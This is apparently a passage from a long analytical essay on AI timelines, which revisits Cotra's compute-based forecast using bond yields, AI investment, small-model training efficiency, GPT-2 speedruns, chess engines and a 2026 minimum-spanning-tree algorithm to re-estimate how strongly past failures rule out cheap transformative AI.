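The 10-year real rate was also 1.6% at the end of 2022, so investors did not think there was an even chance of transformation within ten years. But a 10% chance within 30 years would have added only a third of a percentage point, which nobody could separate from the effects of ageing populations, government borrowing and central banks. Low rates therefore did not rule out a modest expectation of early transformation, only a confident one. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) went too far in treating a one-year real rate of 1.2% as "utterly at odds" with AGI within 20 years, since a one-year bond matures before most of that period.

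That objection is weaker if people expect their share of AI's labour to depend on their wealth. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models this case and finds that interest rates can rise well before any breakthrough. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a different difficulty, which is that the effect on rates depends on the kind of growth AI brings. For example, if AI created valuable new goods that money can't buy today, people might save more to afford them, and rates would rise less or even fall.

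The interest-rate argument also counts against Cotra's own forecast. If investors had accepted her model's probability of about 47% for TAI before 2050, and had expected doom or bliss to follow, 30-year yields would have been about two percentage points higher. Chow and colleagues ran a similar test with her probabilities and also found that rates should have been much higher. Trusting markets enough to rule out the lifetime hypothesis is therefore a reason to doubt the rest of her forecast too. If investors instead underestimated AI in general, market prices are only weak evidence against cheap routes.

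Mispricing in the bond market could also last a long time. Chow and colleagues estimate that if markets were wrong, at least $1 trillion was available to investors in US government bonds alone. But investors who bet on higher rates can collect that money only if other investors change their minds while money is still useful. If that doesn't happen until the transformation arrives, they may be dead by then, or so rich that the profit matters little to them.

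Low rates also raise a problem for D. If investors in 2020 did not expect transformative AI, they had little reason to fund a $100 million attempt at it. So the evidence that seems to count against cheap AI also makes it less likely that anybody tried to build it.

### What investors have done since

Investors now fund AI on a scale that leaves little doubt that someone would pay for a cheap system. Goldman Sachs estimates that data-centre investment will reach $1 trillion in 2026, according to Hindustan Times. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reports that large technology companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in the whole of 2025.

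Real interest rates have risen too. Robertson puts the 30-year US real yield at around 3%, which is close to an 18-year high and 1.4 percentage points above its level at the end of 2022. If the prospect of doom or bliss explained the entire increase, the formula above would imply that investors had raised their probability of either happening within 30 years by about a third.

*AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (The News International, 2026) reports that strategists at the bank ING attribute only about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI and consider inflation and government deficits more important. ING traces about 70% of AI's share to hopes of higher productivity and 25% to corporate borrowing, according to Financial Express' *AI boom blamed for 20% of US bond yield surge*. A fifth of 1.4 points is about 0.3 points, which corresponds to a roughly 8% chance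 of doom or bliss. Even 8% overstates the chance investors give to transformative AI, because hopes of somewhat faster productivity growth would also raise yields.

Other estimates also describe a modest change. The neutral interest rate is the rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. One widely used model's estimate of it rose from 1.36% in early 2025 to 1.65% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' *Bond selloff is likely amplified by obscure economic rate* (2026). Analysts thought AI investment and government debt probably made the true rate higher, but couldn't say by how much. In September 2026, after the head of Anthropic called for AI development to slow down, GlobalCapital's *If you thought AI was frightening* advised bond investors to worry about inflation and deficits first.

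Bond yields around the release of new AI models are harder to interpret. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields on US government bonds fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average around 15 release dates in 2023 and 2024. In their economic model, this means investors either expected less growth or thought extremely good and bad outcomes were less likely. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reproduces the result but finds that yields rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download. When these releases are included, the total effect is hard to distinguish from zero.

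Investors are paying for very large training runs, though on the whole they don't expect AI to transform the economy. This makes the bond market a weak guide to whether transformative AI is near. Companies will train very large models for ordinary commercial reasons, so an attempt to build transformative AI no longer depends on anyone expecting a transformation.

### How to set D(r) in late 2026

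The best defence of the already-affordable update is that the evidence for it gets stronger every year. In 2020 it relied on a guess about what companies would have done. Developers have since trained models at every scale from 1e23 to about 5e26 FLOP, using methods at least as good as those of 2020, on tasks that include most kinds of office work. The two to five years that Cotra's definition allows for design work have also passed. Her cut to the probability between 1e23 and 1e27 FLOP was somewhat too confident for its time, but direct tests have since confirmed most of it.

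For known methods, a reasonable choice is to move her line up by four orders of magnitude. D is then close to 1 at 1e27 FLOP, measured with 2020 algorithms, and falls to 0 at 1e31:

D(r) = (31 − log₁₀ r) ÷ 4

The lower end is fairly safe. Even at Cotra's slow rate of algorithmic progress, the largest run of late 2026 is equivalent to about 4e27 FLOP in 2020 terms. At the central estimate of threefold progress a year, it is equivalent to 4e29, where this line gives a D of 0.35. D is well below 1 there because very few developers have trained models that large, and they have had little time to learn how best to use that much computation or to deploy the results. The upper end reflects cost. With threefold progress, 1e31 FLOP in 2020 terms is about 1.4e28 FLOP today. At the price Cotra projected for 2026, roughly 5e17 FLOP per dollar, that would cost more than $25 billion, compared with $1 billion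 for the largest run.

Replacing Cotra's original cut with this line removes 69% of the invented distribution instead of 31%, and moves the median to about 1e31 FLOP. The two cuts should not be combined, because that would count the early failures twice. The rate of algorithmic progress is so uncertain that the whole line could reasonably move an order of magnitude or more in either direction. Under any of these settings, the evidence now counts heavily against the lower half of the lifetime hypothesis and hardly at all against the medium-horizon hypothesis.

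Undiscovered methods need a separate D, measured in physical FLOP rather than converted to 2020 terms, because better neural networks don't reduce the computation that a completely different algorithm needs. Below about 5e26 FLOP, somebody could afford to run the computation, so D is roughly the chance that somebody would have found the method early enough for its effects to be visible.

That chance has grown since 2020, but by less than spending has. Suppose that all research up to 2020 had a 20% chance of finding the method, and that each further unit of effort is equally likely to succeed. If researchers have done as much work since 2020 as in all the years before, the chance that they have found it by now is 1 − 0.8², or 36%. If they have done twice as much work since 2020 as before, it is 49%. However, if Byrnes is right about a delay of three to six years, we would now see only discoveries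 made before a cutoff somewhere between 2020 and 2023. If the work done between 2020 and 2023 equalled half of all earlier work, the chance of a discovery by 2023 is 28%.

A D of about 0.3 is therefore sensible for undiscovered methods that need less than 5e26 FLOP, falling to 0 for those that need about 1e28 or more. Values from 0.2 to 0.5 are defensible, depending mainly on how much of the research since 2020 explored anything other than neural networks. Most of the new money has gone into making neural networks larger and better, which strengthens the case against a low-compute neural network far more than the case against a low-compute alternative. If AI systems take over more of the search and explore a wider range of ideas, D for undiscovered methods could rise quickly.

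## What earlier budgets can do with later methods

The already-affordable update assumes that what people achieved with a compute budget is a guide to what they could have achieved with it. Using the same amount of computation with newer methods tests that assumption. AlphaStar's 1e23 FLOP is a good budget to test because Cotra was certain that somebody would have succeeded if less than that were enough, and because developers have since trained many language models with about that much computation.

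### Language models on AlphaStar's budget

Microsoft released a small language model called Phi-4-mini in February 2025. According to the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025), it has 3.8 billion parameters, and its training text came to 5 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, training took:

6 × 3.8e9 × 5e12 = 1.1e23 FLOP

Microsoft's description of the hardware supports this figure. The company used 512 Nvidia A100 chips for 21 days, and 1.1e23 FLOP is about 40% of what those chips could do in that time at full speed, a normal rate for training. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $500,000. Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020, so the hardware existed when Cotra was writing.

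GPT-3 took nearly three times as much computation to train as Phi-4-mini and did far worse. On MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, GPT-3 scored 44% and Phi-4-mini scored 67%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-3 solved about 33% even after extra training on similar problems, while Phi-4-mini solved 89%. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, GPT-3 solved none and Phi-4-mini solved 74%.

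These scores probably exaggerate the difference. All three tests appeared in 2020 or 2021, so some of their questions may have leaked into later training data, and Phi-4-mini was also trained to follow instructions. But leaks are unlikely to explain a gap this wide on all three tests.

Microsoft had already got similar results with less compute. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) describes Phi-3-mini, a model of the same size trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. That training takes 7.5e22 FLOP, three quarters of the compute used for AlphaStar. According to the report, the model's quality is about equal to that of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022.

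### Whether the small models needed larger ones

A developer in 2020 could not have followed Microsoft's training method for its small Phi models, because it depends on other language models. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* credits the models' performance to using language models to filter web text and write new training text. An earlier model, Phi-2, matched models 25 times its size trained on ordinary data. For Phi-4-mini, Microsoft improved the filter, added more maths and code, and reused synthetic text made for the larger Phi-4.

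The 1.1e23 FLOP excludes the compute used for this help. Suppose a model with 1e11 active parameters writes 4e11 tokens of training text. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, this takes 8e22 FLOP, nearly as much as training Phi-4-mini. The larger model also has to be trained first. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2e25 FLOP, or 200 times AlphaStar's budget. A company that already has such a model for other purposes can leave out that training compute, but the first developer to try the low-compute route can't. If the small model's abilities depend entirely on the larger one, the low-compute route didn't exist in 2020.

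Other models show how much a developer can achieve without this help. Meta trained LLaMA-13B, released in 2023, on a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other public text, none of it written by language models for the purpose. The model used about a quarter of GPT-3's training computation and beat GPT-3 on most tests. In 2024 the research project DCLM trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2.6 trillion tokens of web text. A simple classifier chose the pages, after learning from examples of good text, many of them written by GPT-4.

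The last column of the table gives the loss that the Chinchilla formula predicts for each model (lower is better).

| Model | Training FLOP | Help from larger language models | MMLU | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.2e23 | None | 44% | 2.00 |
| LLaMA-13B (2023) | 7.8e22 | None | 47% | 2.02 |
| Phi-3-mini (2024) | 7.5e22 | Filtering and synthetic text | 69% | 2.04 |
| DCLM 7B (2024) | 1.1e23 | Examples for the filter | 64% | 2.01 |
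| Phi-4-mini (2025) | 1.1e23 | Filtering and synthetic text | 67% | 2.03 |

The formula predicts almost the same loss for all five, although GPT-3 used three to four times as much computation as the others. GPT-3 was too large for its training text, which had 1.7 tokens per parameter, compared with 77 for LLaMA-13B. In 2020, OpenAI studied how to balance model size against training text and wrongly concluded that extra computation should go mainly into larger models. DeepMind corrected the mistake in 2022, which required no invention. Cotra's definition of "2020 algorithms" includes this improvement, because it came within the years she allowed for design work.

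The rise in MMLU scores from 47% to between 64% and 69% must come from factors the formula leaves out, mainly the choice of text and, for the Phi models, the later stages of training. DCLM achieved most of this rise without any text written for it by a larger model. When DCLM instead trained its classifier on human-written sources like those OpenAI had used for GPT-3, average scores across a range of tests fell by only a few percentage points. Most of the improvement in general knowledge therefore seems to have been possible without a larger model.

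The dependence on synthetic data is probably greater for maths and programming. LLaMA-13B solved 18% of the GSM8K problems and 16% of the HumanEval tasks, far below Phi-4-mini, and the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* attributes that model's strength in both subjects to its synthetic data. But LLaMA-13B's training data also contained little mathematical text of any kind. In early 2024 DeepSeek trained a maths model using about 2e23 FLOP in total. Its training data included a large collection of maths pages that a simple classifier had found on the web, and it solved 64% of the GSM8K problems. Human writing can evidently supply much of the gain here too, though nobody has compared the two sources at this scale with everything else held equal.

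### Retraining GPT-2

Enthusiasts have measured the same kind of waste more precisely with GPT-2. OpenAI trained it in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 units for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, spent $73 and 3.04 hours training a model with a slightly higher average score across 22 tests. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's calculation that the cost has fallen 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

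The cost fell unevenly. According to Willison's *nanochat*, Karpathy's first version, from October 2025, took about 12 hours to slightly outperform GPT-2. At $24 an hour, that is $288, so the cost fell by three quarters in under four months. By March 2026, after a switch to a different training dataset, the run took 2.02 hours and cost $48.

In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy attributes the savings to better hardware, software, algorithms and data. We can roughly estimate the hardware's share from rental prices. In 2019, a TPU unit with a peak speed of 4.2e14 FLOP/s rented for $8 an hour. Karpathy paid $24 an hour for eight Nvidia H100 chips with a combined peak of 7.9e15 FLOP/s. A dollar therefore bought about six times as many operations, which leaves a factor of nearly 100 for software, algorithms and data. With Karpathy's methods and training text, OpenAI could have trained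 GPT-2 in 2019 for roughly $500.

Some of that factor again depends on larger models. Karpathy's $73 run used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages chosen by a classifier trained on the judgements of a 70-billion-parameter model. The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest, avoids this problem by giving every contestant the same hardware and text. According to *modded nanogpt*, contestants use eight H100s to train a network until it reaches a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a broader collection that its makers filtered with fixed rules and simple tools. That target matches the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters.

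The starting time in May 2024 was 45 minutes. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, contestants had cut it to 3 minutes by January 2025 and to 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year. That is 19 times as fast on the same chips.

Part of the gain comes from keeping the chips busier and using less precise arithmetic, which don't reduce the number of operations. The original run processed 10 billion tokens, which takes 7.4e18 FLOP. Eight H100s at their peak 16-bit speed perform 1.1e18 FLOP in 2 minutes and 20 seconds, and real programs run well below the peak. So the number of operations must have fallen at least sixfold, without using any text from a larger model.

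This result also weakens the idea that researchers will already have found any improvement they can test with little computation. The original run cost about $18, so thousands of people could have tried to improve on it. But people found large savings only after a contest gave them a clear target and a reason to try.

Finding a more efficient training method can take far more computation than using it. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) described two weeks in which AI agents worked on a version of the contest that counts training steps. The agents used 14,000 chip-hours on about 10,000 runs and lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. The search therefore used about 10,000 times as much computation as an average run to save 2% of the steps. Cotra's training requirement leaves out this kind of search, so it can greatly understate the computation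 a developer would need to discover the method.

### Chess on a 1994 computer

Chess provides a longer record. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Michael Hippke estimated that Stockfish, a modern chess program, would have matched Deep Blue on a 100 MHz desktop computer from 1994. Modern methods had gained about ten years over older programs, or 2 orders of magnitude in computation.

His follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, gives the ratings behind this estimate. Stockfish 8 was rated about 3,400 on 2020 hardware and about 3,000 with the computation of a good 1997 desktop, which is above Kasparov's highest rating of 2,851. Hippke put the overall reduction in computation at 2 to 3 orders of magnitude.

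The 1994 computer could perform about 7e7 instructions per second, while Moravec rated Deep Blue itself as equivalent to 3e12, about 40,000 times as many. That ratio exaggerates the progress in software, because Deep Blue relied on special chips that examined chess positions in a fixed way, and Moravec's figure is only a rough conversion to ordinary instructions.

A programmer in 1994 therefore had enough computation to run a chess program at world-champion level but no practical way to find one. Stockfish's developers improve it by having slightly different versions play each other in millions of test games, run on volunteers' computers. Nobody could have run that search on the computers of 1994. Programs built on neural networks also lose more strength on slow hardware than other chess programs do, so the most modern approach would not have been the best choice for an old computer.

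Something similar happened with satisfiability, the problem of whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Gwern, a writer who collects examples of large software improvements, cites a 2020 study by Fichte and colleagues that compared programs and computers about 20 years apart. The new programs did better on old computers than the old programs did on new computers.

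Both examples concern the computation needed to run a finished program. They are evidence that the running factor can fall by orders of magnitude on the same hardware, but they are weaker evidence about training, because finding a good program takes computation of its own.

### An algorithm that experts missed for decades

In all these cases, somebody had already reached the same performance with more compute, so later developers knew it was possible. In a case from mathematics, researchers did not know whether an efficient method existed.

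Suppose an engineer wants to connect a set of towns by cable as cheaply as possible, given the price of each possible link. The cheapest set of links that connects every town is called a minimum spanning tree. Any algorithm has to look at each link at least once, so none can do better than linear time, meaning a running time proportional to the number of links. In 1995 researchers found an algorithm that makes random choices and takes linear time on average. The best guaranteed time without random choices, found in 2000, was linear time multiplied by a factor that grows extremely slowly.

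On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song removed that factor in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that this was a huge problem, open for decades, and that his wife, also a computer scientist, had spent about two years on it. The three researchers credit an AI model with all the main ideas and say their own work was checking and simplifying the result.

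Skilled and motivated people had therefore missed an efficient method, though in one sense they already had one. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm that they proved to be as fast as any possible algorithm, up to a constant factor, but they could not work out how fast that was. Now that a linear-time method has been found, we know that theirs takes linear time too, 24 years after they published it.

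The practical reward for solving the problem was small, because companies lost little money by using the older algorithm. Cristian points out in *Can We Compute the Minimum Spanning Tree in Linear Time?* that its extra factor is at most 4 for any network that could physically exist. A way to build transformative AI with little compute would be worth vastly more, so people would search harder for it, but they would have a much less precise idea of what they were looking for.

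A problem's reputation for being hard can also discourage people from working on it. Scientific American reports that AI companies keep finding proofs of supposedly hard conjectures that turn out to need few new ideas. In one case, about covering a network with loops, the AI combined methods that people had already tried and took them a little further. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland suggests that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it is known to be hard. In terms of D, this lowers the chance that researchers find a method even if it is within their reach.

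But long searches can also fail because there is nothing to find. On the same day as the spanning-tree result, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that no small circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a quantity that resembles the determinant of a matrix. Mathematicians had suspected this since the 1970s, partly because nobody had found such a circuit. However, Aaronson also mentions that the two companies recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow any algorithm for a basic form of satisfiability must be. One of the main reasons for believing it was that experts had failed to find a faster algorithm.

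These results show that a failed search is not near-proof that there was nothing to find. They are not a representative sample of open problems, so they don't show how often a failed search misses something.

### What this changes in the estimate of D

Later methods have matched earlier performance with much less computation, about 4 times less for GPT-3, at least 6 times less for the speedrun and perhaps 100 times less for GPT-2 and chess. So it is wrong to assume that developers in 2020 were getting nearly as much as they could from their budgets. If a developer uses 10 to 100 times as much computation as a good method needs, an unsuccessful run of 1e23 FLOP is evidence only against requirements below about 1e21 to 1e22 FLOP.

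We can allow for this in Cotra's cut by moving her whole line for D down by one or two orders of magnitude. For the invented distribution, a shift of one order of magnitude reduces the share of probability removed from 31% to about 23%, and a shift of two reduces it to about 16%. When Cotra made the cut in 2020, it was perhaps twice as large as the evidence justified.

None of this suggests that 1e23 FLOP would have been enough for transformative AI. Phi-4-mini benefited from five more years of research and from text generated by much larger models, yet it is only a useful small assistant. For neural networks, Phi-4-mini and the many models like it are better evidence against a 1e23 FLOP requirement than AlphaStar was when Cotra set D to 1 at that level.
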